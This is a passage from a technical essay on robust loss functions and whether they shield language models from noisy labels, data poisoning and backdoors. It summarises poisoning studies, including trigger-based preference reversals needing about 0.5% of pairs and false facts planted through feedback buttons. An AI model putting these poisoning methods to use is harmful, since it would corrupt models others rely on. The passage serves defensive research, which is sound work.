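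Now suppose that a share η of the labels is wrong, and that each wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other k − 1 classes. The theorem states that the classifier with the lowest symmetric loss on the correct labels also has the lowest loss on the noisy ones, provided that

η < (k − 1) / k

With ten classes, up to 90% of the labels can be wrong. To see why, let L be a classifier's loss on the true label of some picture. The losses on the wrong labels add up to C − L, so the expected loss on the noisy label is

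(1 − η) × L + η/(k − 1) × (C − L) = Cη/(k − 1) + (1 − ηk/(k − 1)) × L

With ten classes and 40% noise, this is 0.4 + 0.56 × L. The noise adds the same constant to every classifier's loss and shrinks the differences between classifiers, but it doesn't change their order. At 90% noise the multiplier reaches zero, because the right label is then no more common than any wrong one.

Under cross-entropy, label noise adds a fraction of the loss summed over all classes. That sum is lowest when the model gives every class the same probability, so wrong labels push the model towards uncertainty.

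The theorem describes only the best possible classifier, which training may not find. If some wrong labels are more common than others, Ghosh and colleagues also assume that each wrong label is rarer than the right one and that some classifier can reach zero loss on the clean data. If the noise rate varies between inputs, it must stay below the limit for every input. A trigger that appears only in poisoned examples breaks this condition, because every label that goes with it is wrong.

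### Results with wrongly labelled pictures

In experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, a network trained on handwritten digits with 60% label noise reached 98.0% accuracy with mean absolute error, compared with 58.9% with cross-entropy. The theorem was a poor guide to results on harder data. The next table gives some of Zhang and Sabuncu's results with 40% noise. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and "class-dependent" means that mislabelled examples from the same class all got the same wrong label, such as trucks labelled as cars. The truncated version ignores an example if the model assigns its label a probability below 0.5.

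| Loss | CIFAR-10, random noise | CIFAR-10, class-dependent noise | CIFAR-100, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 81.9% | 80.1% | 48.2% |
| Mean absolute error | 67.0% | 45.5% | 9.0% |
| Generalised, q = 0.7 | 87.1% | 76.7% | 61.8% |
| Generalised and truncated | 87.6% | 82.3% | 62.6% |

Mean absolute error, the only one of these losses that satisfies the theorem, did worst in every column. Generalised cross-entropy did much better than ordinary cross-entropy with random noise and somewhat worse with class-dependent noise. Zhang and Sabuncu suggest that when similar classes swap labels, the network may become confident in the wrong labels. The same may happen with poisoning, where the wrong examples are also consistent with each other.

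Wang and colleagues reported larger gains. With 80% random noise on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 34.8% with cross-entropy, 40.8% with generalised cross-entropy and 53.8% with symmetric cross-entropy. With 40% noise, cross-entropy reached more than 90% accuracy on one easy class but only about 60% on a hard one, and symmetric cross-entropy raised the lowest class accuracy to 75%. So a robust loss doesn't always sacrifice difficult examples. But the hard classes in this experiment were not rare, since every class in CIFAR-10 has thousands of pictures.

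On CIFAR-100, they used α = 6 and β = 0.1. The multiplier α + β|A|p ranges only from 6 to 6.4, so the loss weights examples almost exactly as cross-entropy does, with gradients about six times as large. Accuracy with 60% noise still rose from 25.4% to 41.5%. The larger gradients may explain part of this, although multiplying cross-entropy by a constant didn't help on CIFAR-10.

Gains were smaller with naturally occurring label errors. On a million clothing pictures from shopping websites, about 62% of them correctly labelled, cross-entropy reached 68.8% accuracy, generalised cross-entropy 69.8% and symmetric cross-entropy 71.0%.

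Many robust losses also end up fitting the wrong labels if training continues. Zhang and Sabuncu's table reports accuracy at the best point in training, as judged on held-out data. In a separate test on CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, they reported accuracy after the last of 100 epochs (passes through the data). Generalised cross-entropy had fallen to 64.8%, barely above the 62.4% earlier researchers got with ordinary cross-entropy. Mean absolute error reached 74.3%, and the truncated version of generalised cross-entropy reached 79.1%.

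Hu and Ma (2026), in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, found the same pattern with generalised cross-entropy and with NCE+AUL, a newer combination of losses. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose quickly with both and then levelled off or declined in several of the five noise settings. Hu and Ma propose two families of losses, one of which compares the observed label with each alternative in turn, and report that a balanced combination of the two does better than either alone.

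The gradient formula suggests that the protection wears off because a wrong label still produces a small gradient, and the same label comes back in every epoch. As the label's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.1, the factor p^0.7 rises from 0.8% to 20%, so the model learns the error increasingly fast. This may matter less in pretraining, which normally shows a language model most documents only once or a few times. But 250 poisoned documents that all teach the same behaviour are a bit like 250 exposures to one wrong label.

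*Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth, 2025) goes further in discounting improbable labels. Its "Piecewise-zero" loss is ordinary cross-entropy when the label's probability, p, is above a cutoff, and zero when p is below it. Its "Blurry" loss, −p^γ log p, falls as p drops below e^(−1/γ), which is about 0.14 when γ = 0.5, so training makes labels below that threshold even less probable. Using these losses to find labelling errors was more accurate than using generalised cross-entropy in nearly all tests. The Blurry loss would be hard to use on text, where the right token often has a probability below 0.14.

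Other researchers are looking for losses that satisfy the theorem and are easier to train. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives a general method for making a loss symmetric and reports promising results with a symmetric form of generalised cross-entropy.

### Slow starts

At the start of training, every token looks like an outlier. A new language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 gives each token a probability of about 1/50,000. At q = 0.7, the factor p^q is then 0.0005, so the correct tokens lose 99.95% of their gradient.

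If we apply gradient descent directly to the logits with a step size of 1, cross-entropy more than doubles such a token's probability in one step. Doubling it takes about 1,100 steps with generalised cross-entropy and about 25,000 with mean absolute error.

Adam would cancel the factor if it shrank all gradients equally, but the factor soon differs between words. Once the model gives a common word such as "the" a probability of 0.05, its factor is 0.12, about 240 times the factor for a word still at 1/50,000. The model would then keep getting better at predicting common words while barely improving on rare ones.

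Zhang and Sabuncu found that mean absolute error severely slowed training even with only 100 classes. When they trained a network on clean CIFAR-100 labels with Adam, it reached 39.9% accuracy after seven epochs with cross-entropy. With mean absolute error, its best accuracy in 2,000 epochs was 38.3%.

Part of the difficulty is that a robust loss may not be convex. Ordinary cross-entropy is convex in the logits, so going downhill would always lead to the best solution if we could set the logits freely. In *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy*, Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual form of generalised cross-entropy is not convex and tends to underfit complex data. They make the problem convex again by replacing softmax with a function that depends on the loss's parameter q, and they report faster convergence.

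A simpler solution is to begin with cross-entropy. Zhang and Sabuncu trained on all the CIFAR-10 data for 40 epochs before their truncated loss dropped any examples. Kang and Hashimoto call this "hotstarting" and note that early losses are a poor guide to which examples are bad. Pellegrino and colleagues got the best results from their Piecewise-zero loss when they first trained with cross-entropy for one epoch. Wang and colleagues instead keep some cross-entropy throughout training, because the model learned slowly from their second term alone.

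A robust loss can also use a pretrained model's confidence to limit the effect of wrong labels. Li, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Gradient Suppression for Label-Noise Prompt Tuning in Vision–Language Models*, adapted CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. With ordinary cross-entropy, enough wrong labels made the adapted model worse than the original. They applied softmax twice before taking the logarithm, which reduces the gradient almost to zero when the model is confident in a label other than the given one. This would be a defect in a new network, but CLIP can already identify what most of the pictures show, so its confidence is a reasonable guide to which labels are wrong.

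This suggests that robust losses are better suited to fine-tuning a language model than to pretraining it. Starting with an ordinary loss and switching later also leaves the model unprotected until the switch. If the model learned a backdoor in that period, it would already give the poisoned continuation a high probability after the trigger, and the robust loss would treat that continuation like any other well-predicted text.

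### Probabilities that no longer match the data

Cross-entropy is lowest when a model's probabilities equal the true frequencies. Robust losses usually give this up. Suppose that in some context each token i really occurs with frequency rᵢ. A model trained with generalised cross-entropy minimises

Σ rᵢ × (1 − pᵢ^q) / q

while keeping the probabilities' sum at 1. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one token to another cannot reduce the loss, so rᵢ × pᵢ^(q−1) must be the same for every token. It follows that

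pᵢ is proportional to rᵢ^(1/(1−q))

Bondugula and colleagues derive the same exponent in a different notation. The exponent is 3.33 at q = 0.7. If people complete a sentence one way 60% of the time and another way 40% of the time, the ratio of 1.5 becomes 1.5^3.33 = 3.86, and the model learns probabilities of 79% and 21%. Under mean absolute error, if the model gives the more common ending probability p, the expected loss is 0.6(1 − p) + 0.4p = 0.6 − 0.2p, which is lowest at p = 1.

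| q | What a real 60% becomes | What a real one in a thousand becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (cross-entropy) | 60% | one in a thousand |
| 0.5 | 69% | one in a million |
| 0.7 | 79% | one in ten billion |
| 1 (mean absolute error) | 100% | zero |

Other robust losses distort the probabilities differently. By the same calculation, symmetric cross-entropy turns 60/40 into about 95/5 with the settings Wang and colleagues used for CIFAR-10. With their CIFAR-100 settings, the loss is so close to cross-entropy that the split stays at 60/40. If a context has three continuations with frequencies of 60%, 30% and 10%, and truncation removes the rarest, the model learns 67%, 33% and 0%.

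This distortion is closely tied to the robustness. Hu and Ma describe a broad class of "asymmetric" losses, which includes the symmetric ones as a special case. By definition, such a loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the most common label. This is useful if the other labels are mistakes. But the loss receives only the labels, so it treats a 40% minority of equally good answers just like a 40% minority of errors.

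A classifier that only has to name the most likely object loses little, because its first choice is still correct. A language model generates text by sampling from its probabilities, so the distortion would make its writing less varied and its answers more certain than the evidence supports. For q below 1, we could in principle undo the distortion by raising each probability to the power 1 − q and rescaling, but this would require accurate estimates of probabilities as small as one in ten billion. Mean absolute error would reduce every probability except the largest to zero, so the original probabilities could not be recovered.

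### Rare truths

The continuation whose probability shrinks from one in a thousand to one in ten billion may be an error, or it may be a word from a village dialect. Language contains an enormous number of rare items. In *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence*, da Costa and Modenesi (2026) discuss a family of formulas from physics that includes generalised cross-entropy. They describe the family's parameter as setting how much rare events count relative to typical ones, and argue that a model should learn this setting rather than have it fixed.

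*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) makes the main theoretical case for letting outliers influence training. Feldman wanted to explain why successful networks fit nearly all their training labels, including strange ones. He treats each class as a mixture of many kinds. Pictures of birds, for example, include different species seen close up, among leaves or against the sky. A few kinds are common and very many are rare, so a training set will contain many kinds only once.

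Some of these one-off examples belong to kinds with a frequency of around 1/n. More examples of those kinds will probably turn up later, and a model that has learned the single example will do better on them. Others are so rare that learning them is nearly useless. Nobody can tell from one example which group it belongs to, so a learner that avoids the useless ones by ignoring all one-off examples also loses those that would have helped.

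Feldman measures memorisation by comparing models trained with and without an example:

memorisation = P(right label after training with the example) − P(right label after training without it)

"Right" here means the label given in the training data, which may be false. Feldman then proves a lower limit on the error of any learner:

error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (expected number of one-off examples the learner fails to fit)

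The number τ is the average true frequency of the kinds that appear exactly once. One numerical example has 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples. The kinds follow Zipf's law, so the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then one of a kind, and τ is 0.47/n. Multiplying the number of these examples by τ gives 8 percentage points. With ten classes, a guess would still be right about a tenth of the time, so a learner that fits none of these examples loses about 7 points of accuracy. This loss is substantial, since the best possible error is about 15%.

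The argument also applies to some wrong labels. If an example is the only one of its kind, the learner should accept its label when that label is more likely to be right than any other, even though some labels accepted this way will be wrong. The expected harm from refusing a label shrinks as the label becomes less trustworthy.

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), Feldman and Zhang tested the theory on image classifiers by estimating how much each training example affected each prediction. They found that the networks memorised outliers and wrong labels, but also examples that significantly improved their accuracy on similar-looking test pictures. The theory also implies that limiting memorisation does the most harm to groups with few examples in the data. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) is, by its own account, the first check of the theory on language tasks.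 *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare items can also help a model handle new combinations of them.

There are good reasons not to apply the argument to every unusual example. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, points out that many memorised examples don't help with any test example. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that memorising errors can harm a model when there are many of them, and that it is unclear how closely the theoretical settings resemble typical data. Feldman assumes that most data are correct, but someone who plants examples can make a false label look like the most likely one.

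We also can't work out from the theorem how many one-off examples a particular robust loss would fail to fit. Models fit wrong labels late in training, which suggests that those trained with generalised cross-entropy may learn many one-off examples after enough epochs, but they would then learn isolated errors as well. In pretraining, where they see each example only a few times, they would probably miss more of both.

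### Weighting by corroboration or source

A model could learn from rare examples without giving every example equal weight. Feldman notes that memorising a wrong label is unnecessary, and can be harmful, if many similar examples have the right one. This suggests giving less weight to examples that other evidence contradicts, rather than to those that are merely surprising.

The probability p does not distinguish between these two cases. If a thousand documents give the capital of France as Paris and one gives it as Lyon, a model trained on the thousand assigns "Lyon" a low probability because the evidence is against it. The model also assigns a low probability to the name of an obscure village's mayor, but only because it has never read about the village. If the two probabilities are equal, generalised cross-entropy reduces both gradients by the same factor.

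The double softmax of Li and colleagues partly separates the cases, since it mainly suppresses labels that conflict with a confident prediction and lets the model learn when it is unsure. This works when there are few classes. A model that is completely unsure among ten labels gives each a probability of 0.1, which leaves a useful gradient. With 50,000 tokens, that probability falls to 0.00002, and the gradient on the correct token's logit is tiny again.

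Another approach uses a small set of trusted examples. Zhang and Sabuncu mention an earlier method that gives more weight to training examples whose gradients resemble those of the trusted set. *SoK* notes that useful rare examples and mislabelled ones look alike when judged by how strongly each affects the model's prediction on itself, but the useful ones also improve the prediction on at least one other example. A trusted set can reveal this difference only if it contains a similar example, which is least likely for the rarest facts.

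Corroboration would probably help against isolated mistakes, but it is weaker against poisoning because the poisoned documents support each other and no clean document contradicts them about the trigger. Changing q wouldn't remove the backdoor from the ideal solution. A continuation that always follows the trigger has r = 1, so the best prediction is p = 1 for every q.

Agreement between documents is better evidence when they come from independent sources. A weight based on source could count 250 pages from one new website as one source, or give an edited encyclopaedia more weight than an anonymous comment. It would also give little weight to the only page about the village dialect if its author were unknown, and an attacker could try to publish under many names or on trusted sites. But a person or a program could at least check where a page came from, which can't be learned from the value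 of p.

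## Do robust losses protect language models from noise and poisoning?

Researchers have tested robust losses on language models mainly to handle poor data or improve fine-tuning, and these losses can help a lot with both. Hardly anyone has tested them against deliberate attacks, so it is much less clear whether they would stop one.

### Leaving out the worst-fitting text

Loss truncation, an early attempt at a robust loss, drops the training examples with the highest losses. In Kang and Hashimoto's tests on news headlines, models trained this way scored 23.2 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a human-written reference. Ordinary models that could choose only among their more likely tokens scored 22.8. On a second data set, truncation raised BLEU, another overlap score, from 0.64 to 0.72.

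They did not expect such scores to show the full benefit, because a model also earns points for reproducing details that the reference writer invented. The truncated model's headlines were also more varied, while one of the ordinary models nearly followed a template.

### Weighting each token by its probability

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, proposed a one-line change to fine-tuning. Their method, dynamic fine-tuning, multiplies each token's cross-entropy by the probability p that the model gave the token:

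dynamic fine-tuning loss = −[p] × log p

The brackets mean that the computer treats this p as a fixed number when it calculates the gradient. The slope of −log p is −1/p, so

gradient = [p] × (−1/p) × ∇p = −∇p

This is the gradient of 1 − p, which is mean absolute error without its factor of 2. That loss did worst of all on Zhang and Sabuncu's mislabelled pictures, but it did very well when Wu and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 100,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions and tested them on five other sets of problems.

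| Model | Average accuracy before fine-tuning | After cross-entropy | After dynamic fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 1.2% | 3.2% | 4.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 1.0% | 6.3% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeekMath, 7 billion | 2.6% | 9.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion | 15.9% | 18.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 21.3% | 23.6% | 37.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered a Qwen coding model's score on a programming test from 62.2% to 54.9%, while dynamic fine-tuning raised it to 67.7%.

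Wu and colleagues blame the factor 1/p in cross-entropy, which they say makes gradients excessively large when p is small. But the gradient on the logits is bounded, so their method mainly removes most of the relative weight that cross-entropy gives to unexpected tokens.

The gain doesn't seem to come from ignoring errors. After training, the model gave its lowest probabilities mostly to tokens such as "the", "let" and commas. A correct solution can be written with or without these, so the model had probably stopped copying the exact wording of the solutions. The researchers also trained a model on its own solutions, keeping only those whose final answers a program had confirmed. Dynamic fine-tuning still reached 35.4%, compared with 24.0% for ordinary fine-tuning on correct solutions.

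Weighting each answer by the probability of the whole answer did not help, and accuracy was 15.8%. The product of hundreds of token probabilities is so small that almost no gradient remains. The successful version therefore weights each token separately, without assessing the document as a whole.

### When the training data contain something new

In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) investigated when such losses help. They used generalised cross-entropy, writing α for q, and also tried values of α above 1.

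The gradient on the observed token's logit has size p^α × (1 − p), which is largest at p = α/(1 + α). The peak is at p = 0 for cross-entropy (α = 0), at 0.5 for mean absolute error (α = 1) and at 0.91 for α = 10, so a high α concentrates training on tokens that the model already predicts well.

They compared tasks by the average probability that a model gave to the tokens of the training answers before fine-tuning.

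| Task and model | Average probability before | Cross-entropy | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 0.81 | 22.7% | 36.5% |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.76 | 6.5% | 10.6% |
| Medicine, Llama 3.1, 8 billion | about 0.5 | 47.2% | 45.9% |
| Letter puzzles, Qwen2.5, 7 billion | about 0.01 | 35.2% | 0% |

The puzzles showed text drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters, and the researchers believed the models' pretraining data contained no such text. Mean absolute error shrinks the gradient of a token with a probability of 0.01 to 1% of its cross-entropy value, so the model learned as slowly at first as a new network. Cross-entropy also worked better in languages with little training text. Wu and colleagues found that it worked better on factual questions from Wikipedia too, raising accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while dynamic fine-tuning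 lowered it to 30.1%.

In mathematics, a simple cut-off worked about as well as a new loss. When Li, Qiu and colleagues kept cross-entropy but ignored tokens with a probability below 0.2, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 38.2%. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the least probable tenth of the tokens caused most of the damage from ordinary fine-tuning.

Mean absolute error performed better relative to cross-entropy as model size increased. In general instruction-following, cross-entropy produced the better model at 3 billion weights, but mean absolute error did at 14 billion. The researchers suggest that similar losses might help late in pretraining, when a capable model still trains on a lot of noisy web text. If so, today's larger models might benefit more than those in the experiments, but they would still learn new facts more slowly than with cross-entropy.

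### Wrong labels

Yuan, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Weed Out, Then Harvest*, added errors on purpose, which none of those experiments did. They replaced some of the labels with wrong ones, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to classify text. The table gives test accuracy with 40% random errors.

| Training | Film reviews, two classes | Film reviews, five classes | Types of question |
|---|---|---|---|
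| Correct labels | 97.0% | 58.1% | 98.6% |
| Wrong labels, ordinary fine-tuning | 64.6% | 49.6% | 90.2% |
| Wrong labels, NoiseAL (best earlier method) | 86.3% | 50.5% | 96.5% |
| Wrong labels, Delora (their method) | 95.8% | 55.6% | 97.6% |

The fall to 64.6% is larger than cross-entropy's ideal solution would produce. If 60% of the labels are right, a model that matched the label proportions would give the right class a probability of 0.6 and so choose it every time. The fine-tuned model had probably memorised many of the individual wrong labels.

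Delora recovers nearly all of the lost accuracy, mainly by sorting the examples. It trains two adapters, steers one towards clean examples and the other towards mislabelled ones, and compares their losses. GPT-4o then relabels the suspicious examples, and Delora learns from the new labels with a robust loss. GPT-4o alone scored 91.5% on the two-class reviews, so it may have contributed much of the gain. Yuan and colleagues' comparison shows how much label noise can damage a language model, but not how much of that damage a robust loss would prevent, because no model in it differed from the ordinary one only in its loss.

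Dutta, Mukherjee and Ghosal (2025), in *NLKI*, used robust losses more directly. They fine-tuned small models to answer questions about pictures, using data in which 10–25% of the labels were wrong. Switching to generalised or symmetric cross-entropy raised accuracy by 2.5% on one data set and 5.5% on another. These gains are useful but much smaller than those in mathematics, where the researchers had not added any noise.

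### Preferences between answers

Many developers train models on pairs of answers, one of which a person preferred. A common method is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. It compares the model with a frozen copy from before this stage, called the reference model. For each pair, let r be an answer's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the reference. DPO calculates a margin g and a loss:

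g = β × (log r for the preferred answer − log r for the rejected answer)

loss = −log σ(g), where σ(g) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

This is cross-entropy for a choice between two options, and β sets how strongly the reference constrains the model. The gradient contains the factor 1 − σ(g), which approaches 1 for a pair the model fits very badly. A pair with a reversed preference label therefore keeps almost its full weight in the gradient.

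Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, examined DPO and four variants, three of them designed to be more robust. They concluded that none has the redescending property, under which the influence of an extreme outlier falls to zero. They then built a version that does, Hölder-DPO, from a family of scores. *Affine Invariant Divergences associated with Composite Scores and its Applications* (2013) had already identified which members of that family are redescending. In Hölder-DPO, the formula for a pair's influence contains an extra factor, σ(g)^γ, which works just like p^q in generalised cross-entropy. They normally set γ to 2.

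| Margin g | Chance the model gives to the recorded preference | Factor in DPO | Factor in Hölder-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| −2 | 12% | 0.88 | 0.013 |
| −5 | 0.7% | 0.99 | 0.00004 |

One of the variants they rejected is Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024). But if we differentiate the formula they give for it, each pair's gradient is also multiplied by a power of σ(g), so Dr. DPO seems to be redescending as well by the usual definition.

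In a test with 40% of the preferences reversed, GPT-4 judged an 8-billion-parameter model's answers against reference answers. The model won 58.0% of the comparisons after training with DPO, 60.6% with Dr. DPO and 63.1% with Hölder-DPO. A 12-billion-parameter model won 60.2%, 62.0% and 64.7%, respectively.

The theory assumes that a model trained on clean data would give the reversed preferences almost no probability. This assumption is reasonable for random mistakes, because many correct pairs train the model toward the opposite preference. It may fail for pairs with a trigger, because no correct pair contains one.

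DPO also weakens the protection at the start of training. The new model is then identical to the reference model, so g is zero for every pair and Hölder-DPO gives them all the same factor of 0.125, even if the pretrained model assigned an answer a very low probability. A poisoned pair loses influence only if the clean pairs push its margin down before the model learns the trigger.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) shows that ordinary DPO can almost completely override a model's initial preferences on poisoned pairs. With 10% of the training pairs poisoned, a Qwen model's preferences matched the poisoned labels in 1.3% of the poisoned pairs before training and 99.6% after one pass through the data. The change carried over only partly to the model's responses to new prompts.

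Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, added a trigger to the prompts of some pairs in a set of 42,537 and reversed the preferences in those pairs. The backdoor required about 4–5% of the data when the pairs were chosen at random, but only 0.5%, or about 212 pairs, when they chose the pairs on which a cleanly trained model had the strongest preferences. Attacks without a trigger needed much more data, and poisoning 25% of the pairs, chosen in this way, had about the same effect as poisoning a random 50%.

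The attacker chooses the pairs whose reversed labels would be least plausible under a clean model. For these pairs, DPO's factor is largest and Hölder-DPO's is smallest. A redescending loss might therefore remove much of the attacker's advantage, at least once training has moved the margins away from zero. Pathmanathan and colleagues tested only DPO, and Fujisawa and colleagues tested only random reversals, so neither study tested this.

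Clean preference data can undo earlier poisoning. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the data in ordinary fine-tuning created a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time, and later DPO on clean data deactivated it. Clean post-training had much less effect on the strongest backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining.

### A method modelled on human perception

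Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, changed preference training to resemble the way people perceive probabilities. They drew on prospect theory, the account of human choice by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which people replace a probability a with a distorted one:

perceived probability = a^γ / (a^γ + (1 − a)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.61, Tversky and Kahneman's estimate for gains, a 1% chance of the best outcome is weighted as if it were about 5.5%. In prospect theory, people give extreme outcomes more weight than their probabilities warrant, whereas a robust loss reduces the influence of extreme examples.

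Every few steps, the method replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the model being trained. It also keeps the ratio of a token's new probability to its reference probability between about 0.22 and 4.5, and tokens outside that range add nothing to the gradient.

The humanline versions were meant to make training on existing answers, which takes fewer resources, work as well as training on answers that the model writes as it learns. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, training on newly written answers had led to 1.3 to 1.6 times as many wins against a strong rival as training on existing ones, and the humanline versions closed that gap. In mathematics, the model solved 59% of the test problems whether it got new answers at every step or only once every 64 steps.

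Updating the reference produced most of the improvement, and the limit on the ratio produced the rest. Only the limit resembles a robust loss, but it restricts how fast a token's probability changes, not how surprising the token is. A token that is equally improbable under both models has a ratio of 1 and keeps its gradient. Because the reference is repeatedly updated, nine consecutive 4.5-fold increases would raise a token's probability from one in a million to more than one half. Liu and colleagues did not test the method on poisoned data, and found that it worked significantly worse on the quarter of the answers the model had considered least likely.

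### The missing experiment

We know of no experiment that trained the same language model on the same poisoned data with both cross-entropy and a robust loss. The closest is *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), in which Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues showed that an ordinary user could plant false facts through the approval buttons that some services use to collect training data. They fine-tuned Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights, mostly on 2,000 examples, 10% of which were poisoned. When they put the poisoned answers directly into the data, the model chose the planted falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions. Its general knowledge score fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

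The attack worked with both DPO and another method called KTO, so Hillel and colleagues conclude that the weakness isn't specific to one loss. The comparison is informative because the two losses have different shapes. DPO uses −log σ, like cross-entropy, while KTO uses 1 − σ, like mean absolute error. KTO's gradient contains the factor σ × (1 − σ), which approaches zero for examples the model fits very badly.

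So a redescending loss did not stop this attack. It was unlikely to, because KTO also measures answers against a reference model and every example begins at σ = 0.5, where the gradient is strongest. The attackers also used prompts to which the model was already fairly likely to give the false answer.

### Poison that the model learns quickly

Since a robust loss stops helping once the model has learned a backdoor, what matters is how long the poison stays surprising.

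In image classifiers, the loss on poisoned examples usually doesn't stay high for long. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, tested nine kinds of attack by training networks with cross-entropy on small pictures, 10% of them poisoned. In every case, the average loss fell much faster on the poisoned pictures than on the clean ones. For six of the attacks, it was almost zero after two passes through the data. The stronger the attack, the faster the loss fell, because a trigger that always comes with the same label is easier to learn than the appearance of a real object, such as a cat.

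They used this speed to build a defence that works in the opposite way to a robust loss. Early in training, it picks out the 1% of examples with the lowest losses, and later it trains the network against them. The average success rate of ten attacks fell from 97.7% to 7.7%. Removing low-loss examples alone did not work, because some poisoned pictures kept a high loss, and 50 or 100 of them were enough for the most powerful attacks to succeed.

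After the first two passes over such data, loss truncation would instead have dropped difficult clean pictures and kept most of the poisoned ones.

### Poison that the model never starts to learn

A pretrained language model can give a strange token a probability of one in a million, far below the 0.1 that an untrained classifier gives each of ten labels. For a toy calculation of the effect, suppose the same token always follows a trigger, and each exposure raises its logit by the size of the gradient while the other logits stay fixed. The table gives the approximate number of exposures before the token reaches a probability of one half.

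| Starting probability | Cross-entropy | Generalised cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 8 | 13 |
| 0.001 | 8 | 180 | 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 15 | 23,000 | 1,000,000 |

With 250 exposures, a model trained with generalised cross-entropy would learn a token whose initial probability was one in a thousand, but not one whose initial probability was one in a million. With ordinary cross-entropy, it would learn both almost immediately.

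The letter puzzles are the best evidence that something like this happens in real models. Those training examples were consistent with each other, as poisoned examples are, and cross-entropy taught the Qwen model to solve 35.2% of the puzzles. With mean absolute error, it solved none. Training with mean absolute error still changed the model, though. A score for how closely its answers resembled the right ones fell from 44.9 to 10.2, so a robust loss might prevent a backdoor and still do damage. The puzzle answers used in training were also correct, so the loss can stop a model from learning correct examples as well as false ones.

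The type of poison matters as well. If an attacker draws gibberish evenly from a vocabulary of N tokens, the average of 1 − p over those tokens is

1 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N = 1 − 1/N

The average mean absolute error on random gibberish is the same whatever the model predicts, so the gradients cancel out on average. A robust loss should therefore be best at resisting the kind of attack used in the best-known pretraining example, which relied on 250 documents. The gradients don't cancel in this way for a backdoor that always produces the same harmful command.

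Poisoned examples don't have to be improbable, either. In the German experiment by Clarke and colleagues, a copy of the same model wrote the poisoned lists of numbers, so most of their tokens were probably unremarkable. Adam could also cancel some of a robust loss's protection on weights that other text rarely uses.

In pretraining, developers would probably have to start with cross-entropy and switch to a robust loss later. If 250 poisoned documents were spread evenly through the text, the model would have trained on about 25 of them after a tenth of the training, and the larger models that Souly and colleagues tested showed little effect before about 100. Switching at that point might be early enough to prevent the poisoning, but the model would then have to learn most of its rare facts under a loss that barely responds to them.

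## Can influence be limited without changing the loss?

A loss that gives surprising tokens less influence also makes the model learn rare facts more slowly. Developers can keep cross-entropy and limit influence in other ways, as Sun and colleagues did when they discarded the largest weight changes. They can also reduce the size of each example's gradient, combine the gradients differently or remove suspicious text.

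### Clipping each example and adding noise

In the earlier example, three clean gradients pointed east and a much longer one pointed north. Clipping the gradient of the whole mini-batch still let the outlier determine nearly all of the update. Per-example clipping caps each gradient before averaging. With a cap of 1, the average is 0.75 east and 0.25 north, so the outlier has the same weight as each clean example.

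The cap does nothing to a poisoned sequence whose gradient has an ordinary length. The standard method, DP-SGD, therefore also adds random noise:

change in the weights = −η × (sum of the clipped gradients + noise) / B

The noise on each weight follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ × C, where C is the cap and σ sets the strength of the noise. One example can add at most C to the sum, so noise of a similar size makes it hard to tell from the trained model whether that example was in the data.

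This property is called differential privacy, because researchers first wanted it to protect the people whose data a model learns from. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) gives the usual definition. Take any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set S of possible trained models. Then

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

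A small ε means that one example has little effect on the trained model, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. If S is the set of all models with a certain backdoor, one poisoned example can multiply the chance of getting such a model by at most e^ε, plus δ.

### Why the guarantee fades with more poison

To find the guarantee for k poisoned examples, we can turn the clean training set into the poisoned one by changing one example at a time. Let P₀ be the chance of a backdoored model with clean data and P_k the chance with k poisoned examples. If δ is zero, each change multiplies the limit by e^ε:

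P₁ ≤ e^ε × P₀

P₂ ≤ e^ε × P₁ ≤ e^(2ε) × P₀

P_k ≤ e^(kε) × P₀

So ε becomes kε, and the limit grows exponentially with the number of poisoned examples. The δ terms also add up. With them, the limit given in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) is

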